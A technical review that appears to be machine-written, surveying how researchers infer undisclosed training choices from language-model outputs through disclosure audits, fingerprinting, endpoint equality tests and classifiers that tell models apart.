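# Inferring undisclosed training choices from a language model's outputs

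## What developers leave undisclosed and what outsiders can observe

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its training recipe consists of the data and its proportions, the order of the training stages, the objectives, the reward signals for good replies, and the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate). Developers of closed models publish little of this, so researchers try to infer parts of it from the models' outputs. Evidence from classifiers suggests this is at least partly possible, since classifiers that see only replies can tell leading chat models apart far more often than chance.

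Suppose a researcher sends the same thousand weak essays to chat models from two developers and asks for an honest opinion of each. One model praises the essay in 40% of its replies, the other in 15%. The researcher suspects that a training choice explains the difference. The first developer may have trained its model on users' ratings, or on replies from an older model that already flattered people. To test either guess, the researcher first has to know at which stage of training the developer would have made such a choice.

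### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. It adjusts the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web, books and code. The developer's main choice here is the data mixture, which is the share of the corpus that comes from each language, domain or source. The developer also chooses the filters, the model's size and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

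Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more selective corpus, often with a large share of mathematics, code, long documents or machine-written text. Developers choose which material to emphasize and how late in training to introduce it. Some count this stage as part of pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

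Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, so it matters who or what wrote them. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other. The developer chooses the judges (paid annotators, users, or another model) and their instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward can come from a software test, a known answer, or a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. In the last case, reinforcement learning also optimizes for preferences, so the distinction between these two stages is not strict.

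A language model's flattery could have many sources. The example replies it was trained on might open with compliments, or annotators might prefer replies that agree with them, and training with a reward model might pass that preference on. The flattery might also come from a system prompt, the hidden instruction that a developer places before the user's message, which changes the model's behavior without changing its weights.

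Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), can happen at several of these stages. The teacher's text can be used in the mid-training corpus or as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher flatters users, the student may learn to do the same, even though nobody at the company training the student chose that behavior.

### What developers disclose

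The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies against 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Several indicators cover what a researcher inferring training choices wants to know: the language and domain composition of the data, the sources of synthetic data, the training stages and their objectives, and the models from which a model derives, including any teacher. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The project's findings page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the group of indicators that includes model dependencies.

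The fall from 58 somewhat overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. But part of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, add little about training. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training consists of a few general sentences about diverse datasets, filtering, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. OpenAI also credits the model's better alignment to improvements "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not describe them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* at least separates pretraining data from post-training data, and lists instruction-tuning,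 reinforcement learning and human-preference data as types of post-training data.

The EU's AI Act now requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that no leading developer had done so. More summaries have appeared since enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counts 80 in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with 46 further models that appear to need a summary but lack one.

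OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 show how much these documents disclose.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public dataset named | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | Common Crawl |
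| Models behind the synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6; unnamed internal and third-party models | Unnamed speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, some of them internal |
| User data | Chats from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or allow the use |
| Dependence on an earlier model | Not a modification or fine-tune of one | "Not applicable" |
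| Shares by language or domain | None given | None given |

Both companies ticked the top size band, so the template doesn't distinguish a corpus of 11 trillion tokens from one of 60 trillion. It also has no field for training stages, objectives or reward signals. This is the worst gap for the flattery question, because the template doesn't cover the instructions given to preference judges. The entries on user data come closest to filling it. Anthropic mentions thumbs ratings as one way a chat can enter training, and such ratings could plausibly favor replies that please, but neither company states how much of this data it used or at which stage.

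The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Opus 5's a C and a D+. One summary from the small French developer Pleias got an A+ for both, so the form allows more detail. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complained that most providers name Common Crawl without stating which of its dated versions they used, and that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for software developers gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, while the EU summary gives August 6 as the latest date of data collection. Both dates can be correct if the later data was used in post-training, but OpenAI does not say which training stage each date refers to.

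Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little about its training. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights and scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) page, however, describes the Nemotron family as open in weights, training data and recipes. Researchers can test an inference method on models like these and check its results against the published information.

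### Identity, descent and recipe

People who ask where a model's behavior comes from often confuse three questions: which model it is, which model it was derived from, and how its developer trained it.

Outsiders may not know which model a named product uses. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, describes Reflection 70B, which its maker announced in September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, a user alleged that the service was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an added prompt and a filter that deleted the word "claude". A researcher can check such a claim by looking for a behavioral fingerprint, a pattern in the outputs stable enough to distinguish one model from others. A match would expose the relabeling but reveal nothing about how Anthropic trained Sonnet.

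*SoK*, a survey of fingerprinting by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), defines an ideal test of descent as a function A(Mₛ, Mₒ) that returns 1 if the suspicious model Mₛ derives from the source model Mₒ, and 0 otherwise. It cites several studies suggesting that Pangu-Pro-MoE may have come from Qwen-2.5. A developer can derive a model from another by continuing to train the other model's weights, or by starting afresh and distilling from its outputs. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra did not start from an earlier model's weights but did train on text from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, so it descends from those models through their outputs.

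Other disclosures are ambiguous about what a new model shares with its predecessor. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the model "is based on Gemini 3 Pro", but not at what stage of training the two diverged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 introduces it as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, which could mean either a new base model or further post-training of the old one.

This distinction is also hard to make with outside tests. Finlayson lists distinguishing fine-tuning from distillation as an open problem and warns that "similarity is not provenance", because models with similar data and architectures can behave alike without any copying. Shao and colleagues therefore require that a good fingerprint not match independently developed models.

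The flattery researcher wants to know the recipe, which is the hardest of the three to infer. Finlayson calls it an open question whether anyone can infer from a model's published weights how its developer trained it, and lists one part of the problem, identifying the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), as not yet researched. Knowing the descent narrows the search, because if two chat models share a base model, the difference in flattery arose after pretraining or in deployment. Identifying the specific choice still requires causal evidence. A classifier that perfectly separates the two developers' models can identify whose model produced an output, but it can't show which choice caused the flattery, since any difference in recipe or a system prompt could make the models separable.

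### Levels of access

Shao and colleagues divide methods into white-box, where the auditor can inspect the model's parameters, and black-box, where the auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. Several methods need a level of access between these two, so a finer division is more useful here.

| Access | What the researcher has | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Prompts in, replies out | Classifiers that tell models apart; distillation tests that compare wording |
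| Log-probability | The probability of each token in a text the researcher supplies | Most membership inference; distillation tests that compare probabilities |
| Published tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text | Data-mixture estimates |
| Earlier checkpoint | A saved version from before the training in question | Tests that subtract a reference model's scores |
| Weights | Every parameter | Direct comparison of weights to establish descent |

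Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers may subtract the scores of another model, called a reference model, from those of the model under study to remove effects unrelated to the training in question, such as a sentence being easy for any model to predict.

The rows are not strictly ordered. A developer can publish a tokenizer and keep the weights closed, and an earlier checkpoint may itself be open only to text queries. However, anyone who can run the model from its weights can also read its log-probabilities. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities only for tokens the model generates, which is not enough to score a supplied text. Developers have a reason to limit access to probabilities. Finlayson describes attacks that recover a model's final layer from its logits, the raw scores used to compute the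 probabilities.

*AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the models tracked in 2025 were most commonly released through an API, an interface that lets programs send prompts. A researcher studying two closed chat models should therefore expect text-only access, plus a tokenizer if the developer has published one.

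### Measures of accuracy

Papers on these methods report results using a few different measures, and the same test can score well on one and poorly on another.

- Chance level is the score that guessing would get. With five models and equal numbers of replies from each, it is 20%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. A classifier that assigns 870 of 1,000 replies to the correct model has an accuracy of 87%.
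- The true positive rate is the share of real cases that a test flags. If 100 texts were in the training data and the test flags 30 of them, the rate is 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags anyway. If it flags 5 of 100 texts that were never in the training data, the rate is 5%.
- AUC is the chance that the test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive wins in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75.
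- A closed-set test assumes that the true answer is among the candidates. Given 100 replies from a sixth model, a closed-set test with five candidates gets all 100 wrong.
- An open-set test may return "none of these". If it does so for 80 of those 100 replies, it still pins the other 20 on a model that did not write them.

When a test is used to make an accusation, its false positive rate usually matters most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are distilled from a certain teacher, and a test for this has a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. The test would flag 9 of the 10 students and about 50 of the other 990 models, so roughly five in six of the models it flags would be falsely accused.

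## Collecting outputs and checking which model produced them

The flattery comparison depends on each reply coming from the model it is attributed to, running as its developer trained it. This can fail to hold for reasons unrelated to training, so a researcher has to collect replies in a way that exposes such failures and test for them before drawing conclusions about a training recipe.

### Collecting comparable replies

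Both models should receive exactly the same prompts. For the flattery question these are the essays, but the researcher also needs a second set to check identity, made up of prompts that different models answer differently. Asking for any word works badly, because the 44 models tested in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. Asking for a random number between 1 and 100 looks more promising. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked each model 30 times. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53.

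A model normally samples each reply from a probability distribution, so one reply is weak evidence of how it usually answers. The best way to divide a fixed number of queries depends on the purpose. To estimate how often a model flatters, it is better to collect one reply to each of a thousand essays than ten replies to each of a hundred, because replies to the same essay tend to be similar. Identity tests require several replies to each prompt because they compare the distributions of those replies.

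The researcher should also fix the temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is), the maximum length, the system prompt and any reasoning mode. Decoding settings barely affect the accuracy of classifiers that tell models apart, but they can affect the behavior under study. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 can change benchmark scores by as much as 10%. Setting the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most probable token, doesn't guarantee identical replies. In Bruckner's data, about one in ten prompts still got varying answers from the same model at the same provider.

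Bruckner's record-keeping is a good example. For every request, he stored the exact reply, the time, the delay, the company that ran the model, the model name the service returned and the number of tokens used. He shuffled the requests so that failures from rate limits would spread evenly over the prompts, and he coded refusals and empty replies separately instead of dropping them. A researcher comparing two models should also query both over the same days and request a dated version of each, because developers can point an alias such as "latest" to a new model at any time.

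### What can change after training

The company that runs a model can alter its outputs without any retraining by its developer:

- It can add a hidden system prompt.
- It can quantize the model, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money.
- It can route requests to different hardware or software depending on load.
- It can silently update the model behind an unchanged name.
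- If it is a reseller, it can substitute a cheaper model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied shadow APIs, its term for unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell access. It identified 17 of these services and found their addresses in the code of 187 academic papers. It then audited 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) from three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

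Someone who had bought access from one of these resellers might have blamed the low score on Google's training data. The score alone doesn't prove that the reseller substituted another model, since an unstable service could also produce wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat even that match as support rather than proof.

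### Testing an endpoint against a reference

The most general check compares replies from the endpoint with replies from a trusted copy of the model, to test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a four-step version that needs access only to the text of the replies.

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from the reference and from the endpoint, with the same settings.
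2. Score the similarity k of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Combine the scores into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]. Here p and p′ are two reference replies, q and q′ are two endpoint replies, and E is the average over all such pairs.
4. Pool the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and recompute the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the real one.

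Suppose two reference replies match at 12% of positions on average, two endpoint replies at 14%, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 10%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.06. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three percentages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. At a 5% false positive rate and ten replies per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting a change from full to half precision. It was sensitive to further training, detecting the change more than half the time after Llama-3 8B had been fine-tuned on code for 42 steps, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. In simulation, it detected every swap between models from different families,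 but only about three-quarters of the swaps between some pairs of Llama models.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint was flagged only if its replies differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and half precision. Eleven were flagged, including all of Perplexity's. The replies from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, the company learned of the work only when it was published.

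Closed models have no public weights to compare against, so the reference has to be the developer's own API or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Comparison with the developer's API can show that a reseller's model differs from the developer's, while comparison with earlier outputs can show that an endpoint has changed. The test can't distinguish a quantized model from one with an added system prompt, because it only detects a difference. The researcher can choose the prompts, so the essays themselves can be used for the test. A reseller would then find it hard to pass by sending only known test prompts to the real model.

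### Identification from one-word answers

A failed two-sample test does not show which model did answer. Identifying it requires fingerprints of many candidate models, which Bruckner collected. He gave 165 models ten short tasks, such as naming a random color, a favorite number or the result of a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of task and language 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44 in total.

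Bruckner measured the distance between two models by taking the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions for each combination and averaging the results. For distributions P and Q with average M, the divergence is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) over all answers x. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between halves from different models.

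An auditor accepts an endpoint's claimed identity if its distance from the reference is below a threshold. At the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one. A 7.3% error rate is good for a screening test but too high to support an accusation, since it means accepting almost 2,000 of the 27,060 false identity claims that Bruckner simulated.

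The test also does worse when the reference comes from another provider, with its AUC falling from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and ten pairs exceeded his limit for normal variation. That limit is the 5th percentile of distances between different models, so a pair can exceed it and still be closer than most pairs of different models. Bruckner therefore overstates the result when he describes the ten pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are. GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, for example, had a distance of 0.392, which is below the median for different models. The most distant pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B, had a distance of 0.716.

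The most suggestive match involved Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Its distance from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B was 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers. This is good evidence of a close relationship, but it can't show whether Writer trained the model further or on what data. Post-training can also hide a model's origin. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B derives from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

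A serious limitation of the method is that it leaves out current models that always reason before answering. Bruckner excluded them because an answer after reasoning comes from a different process than a direct one-word reply. The exclusion removed OpenAI's o-series and flagship chat endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a single visible word.

### Detecting a changed configuration

A researcher who collects replies over several weeks also has to know whether the model changed during that time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system for detecting such changes. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. If the model shows its reasoning, the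 system removes the reasoning first.

It then computes the energy distance between the new vectors and those from the first round. The formula, 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖, has the same structure as the MMD but uses distances between answers instead of similarities. Random re-splitting again gives a p-value. The system accumulates evidence over successive rounds. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system declares a change and starts again from a new baseline.

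On self-hosted models, Stability Monitor detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantization in the first round after each one. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds to detect. There were no false alarms, but commercial services are noisier than a single local machine. In November 2025, nearly every round set off an alarm for DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2, while the version served by Moonshot, which developed the model, showed no change. An alarm in December for another host, Parasail, came from a move to other hardware after a machine failed, so even a confirmed change may leave the model's weights untouched.

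Richardeau and colleagues tried to identify the configuration itself. Their method, FLIPS, asks a model for a random sequence of 500 symbols, using only two symbols such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and they fail in different ways. FLIPS computes 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard test suite for random number generators, and feeds them to a classifier. The team tested it on 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models. The configurations differed in model, temperature, system prompt, quantization and whether someone had edited out the model's refusals.

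With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right configuration 76.6% of the time in a closed-set test, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. It did poorly in an open-set test that held out 10% of the configurations. It flagged only 41% of the samples from the held-out configurations as unknown, and 77% of all the samples it flagged came from known configurations.

The first version of the paper reported 96.2% closed-set accuracy from eight queries, but a data leak inflated this figure. Some of the statistics are undefined for some sequences, and the code filled the gaps with an average specific to each configuration. Because it computed these averages before separating training data from test data, the filled-in values in the test data revealed the correct configuration. Without the leak, the original method scores 24.6%, and the redesigned one reaches 60.1% with eight queries.

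### How far a system prompt moves a fingerprint

System prompts usually leave the underlying model recognizable. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had Qwen-4B-Instruct hold ordinary conversations with six models, including a copy of itself, under 40 system prompts, on topics such as customer support and negotiation. A classifier that used word frequencies and style was 98% accurate at identifying which of the six models was speaking. The team reports holding out whole system prompts only for a different task, so accuracy could be lower under a prompt the classifier hasn't seen. The FLIPS results also suggest that the model remains recognizable. FLIPS made 1% as many errors as random guessing when identifying the underlying model, compared with 25% as many when identifying the system prompt.

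The system prompt alone can leave a detectable trace in a model's outputs. White and colleagues distinguished between two known prompts on the same model with 91% accuracy on average. Accuracy was nearly 99% when one prompt was a short summary of the other, but below 80% when one was a paraphrase of the other. For prompts absent from training, they built a classifier to predict whether two conversations came from the same configuration. It reached an AUC of 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per configuration. With 50, it correctly identified 76% of matching configurations at a false positive rate of about 7%.

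The team also adapted Gao and colleagues' test to this task, and it reached an AUC of only 0.60. The older test was at a disadvantage here because it is designed for ten replies to each of 25 prompts and had only a single pair of conversations.

A successful identity check therefore does not rule out a system prompt as the cause of the flattery. The researcher can narrow down the cause by comparing the developer's chat app with its API, where customers write their own system prompts. If the model flatters people only in the app, the likely causes are the app's system prompt or a different model version. If it flatters people in both, training becomes more likely, but the developer may also add hidden instructions to API requests. None of these tests can detect instructions that have been there since the first query, because the researcher has no version of the closed model without them to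 compare with.

### Checks to pass before using outputs as evidence

A researcher should run the following checks before treating any difference as evidence about training.

| What could be wrong | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Split each model's replies into two random halves and compare them | The halves differ about as much as two different models do |
| Substituted model | Compare the reseller's replies with those from the developer's API, then with fingerprints of other models | The two-sample test finds a difference, and the replies are closest to another model |
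| Quantization or different serving software | Compare with published weights at full and half precision, or with the developer's API | The test finds a difference, but the replies are still closest to the claimed model |
| Routing | Group the replies by provider and time of day | The groups differ from each other, or nearly every new fingerprint sets off an alarm |
| Silent update | Repeat the identity prompts before, during and after collection | The distance from the first fingerprint jumps and stays high |
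| Stored replies | Look at the variety and delay of repeated answers at temperature 1 | Identical answers arrive almost instantly |
| Hidden reasoning | Compare the tokens used with the visible text | The model uses dozens of tokens for a one-word answer |
| Hidden system prompt | Repeat the study in the app and through the API | The behavior changes, but the model's identity does not |

A pass is weak evidence if the test used few samples, since Gao and colleagues' test misses about a quarter of typical alterations at ten replies per prompt. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, will produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time, so the researcher should repeat a failed test on fresh replies before discarding the data.

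## Training a classifier to tell models apart

Once the replies have passed these checks, the researcher can measure how much two models' outputs differ overall. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that predicts which model wrote a given reply. If it does better than chance on replies that were not in its training data, the two models' outputs differ in some way it can detect. Working out what this reveals about the models' training is harder, because a classifier can often separate models that share almost every training choice.

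The approach has two older roots. In 2011, the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested how well classifiers could guess which dataset an image came from, as a way to expose biases in the datasets. Authorship researchers, meanwhile, had long identified human writers from their use of common words. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, applied that technique to language models. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, and trained a classifier on the counts. On one set of texts by humans, ChatGPT and Claude, its average F1 score was 0.91 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions that are right.)

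McGovern and colleagues also found that models from the same family often use parts of speech in similar proportions. The LLaMA models had similar profiles at every size, although BigScience's models did not. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for chat changed its profile but not its architecture, which the team took as a sign that the fingerprints may come from training data. The similarity within families is weak evidence for this, since models in a family usually share a tokenizer and an architecture as well as data.

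### A test on chat models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested much stronger classifiers on commercial chat models. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Send the same prompts to every model and collect 11,000 responses from each. Chat models answer prompts from UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, while base models continue passages of web text.
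2. Use 10,000 responses per model for training and hold back 1,000 for validation.
3. Take an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and add a layer that gives each candidate a score. The team's best results came from one called LLM2vec.
4. Fine-tune it on the first 512 tokens of each training response, with the name of the source model as the correct answer.
5. Measure its accuracy on the validation responses.

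| Models | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral | 96.3% | 25% |
| Base versions of those four | 87.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 instruct, from 7 to 72 billion parameters | 59.8% | 25% |

Instruct models, which are open-weight models that have been through post-training, were easier to tell apart than their base versions. This suggests that post-training makes models more distinctive, but the base models were also run with different prompts and decoding settings from the instruct models, which may account for some of the difference. Most pairs of base models were still easy to tell apart. The exception was Llama and Qwen, which the classifier distinguished with 81.7% accuracy.

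A classifier trained on one collection of prompts can also work well on others. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers for the instruct models on one of four prompt collections and tested them on the other three, two of which contain real user conversations. Accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. Older embedding models also did well, and even ELMo, from 2018, scored 90.8% on the chat models. Ten training samples were enough for 40.3% accuracy on the four instruct models, so a researcher with a small budget can learn something from far fewer replies.

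### Results on newer models

The chat models in this experiment date from 2024, and the team queried them between November 2024 and February 2025. All five developers have since released newer generations. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) reports a similar test on eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The test used 799 prompts and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which reached 81.4% accuracy, where chance is 12.5%.

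That is lower than 97.1%, but the newer test had more candidates, a simpler classifier and much less training data, so the drop doesn't show that models have become more alike. When Sun and colleagues used logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, they got 85.5% on their five chat models. The comparable classifier in the newer study scored 80.1% on eight models, so the two generations of models look about equally easy to separate.

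In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models a single text and asked which model had written it, without training a classifier or providing a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35.1% of those from the other eight labs.

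Fable 5.2 matched only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026 to the exact model that wrote it. It usually named an older model from the same lab, presumably because its training data contained more text from models that had been public for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 could also recognize the lab behind two models released after it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, so some part of a lab's style persists from one model to the next. This could happen because labs train new models on text from earlier ones, as OpenAI disclosed it did for GPT-6 Astra, or because their instructions to annotators change little.

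### Where the signal lies

Sun and colleagues investigated what their classifiers relied on by removing or altering part of the information in the responses and training a new classifier on the modified responses.

| Change to the responses | Chat models (chance 20%) | Base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Remove punctuation and formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Also shuffle the words | 88.9% | 68.3% |
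| Shuffle the letters instead | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Keep only the markdown formatting | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translate into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarize in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Most of the signal remains when the words are shuffled, so much of it must lie in which words a model uses and how often. The phrases that best distinguished the models were ordinary ones: GPT-4o favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the others. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, because models tend to open their replies in characteristic ways.

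Chat models use Markdown symbols to produce headings, bold text and lists. A classifier given only these symbols, with a placeholder for all other text, identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. For base models, accuracy was 38.5%, not far above chance. This suggests that chat models acquire most of their formatting habits in post-training, although the base models also had less occasion to use headings because they were continuing web pages.

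Formatting and length explain only part of the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the instruct models were told to answer in plain text, and it was 93.0% when they were told to keep to one paragraph and 100 words.

Accuracy stayed above 90% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased all the responses, even though this should have replaced much of each model's vocabulary with GPT-4o mini's. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning identifies a model better than exact wording does. But a paraphrase can also keep a response's length, layout and order of points, which are not meaning in the ordinary sense. Accuracy dropped to 58.1% on summaries, which lose most of that structure.

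Modarres and colleagues tested this more strictly by combining the changes. Paraphrasing alone reduced their eight-way accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%. When they also cut the opening and closing words and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, it fell to 55.9%, so a substantial signal remained after both rewording and stripping. Stripping those surface features without rewording also reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used only embeddings, from 66.0% to 50.9%. Embeddings therefore don't isolate meaning, and some of what looks like a difference in content is a difference in style.

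Researchers can also ask a language model to describe the differences. Sun and colleagues showed a judge model an unlabeled pair of responses 35 times and had it summarize its notes. The judge described GPT-4o as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as concise and direct. In the explanations that Desai and colleagues collected in 2026, the signs of Claude's writing included dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes. The two studies used different kinds of writing, so part of this contrast comes from the task. Still, a fingerprint measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

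### Separating models that share their training data

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested which training choices make models separable. They trained their own models, changing one factor at a time, and checked whether a classifier could still tell the models apart.

One experiment used public base models of about 7 billion parameters from six families: Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2, Falcon, Pythia and Sarashina2. Each model continued the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages. A fine-tuned classifier identified the right family from the continuations 85.0% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens was right 49.2% of the time.

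Some of the tokens that identified a model family also suggest how its developer prepared the data. Sarashina2 often produced "XXXX", which websites and data cleaners use to mask phone numbers and email addresses. Pythia and Llama 2 produced labels such as "Category" and "Tags", which come from the edges of web pages. These clues are more useful for inferring a training recipe than the classifier's accuracy, because each suggests a specific choice that further tests could examine.

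Suzuki and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Three differed in size. Another seven had the same architecture and 1 billion parameters, but differed in learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) or random seed. In their setup, the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the training data. They compared three models at a time, so chance accuracy was always 33.3%.

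| What differed | Fine-tuned classifier | Token counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters | 55.6% | 39.0% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Random seed: initial weights and data order | 46.1% | 44.5% |
| Weight decay | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| Initial weights only | 39.9% | 38.0% |

The classifier beat chance every time, even when the models differed only in their random seed. The ability to tell two models apart is therefore, on its own, no evidence that their developers made different training choices.

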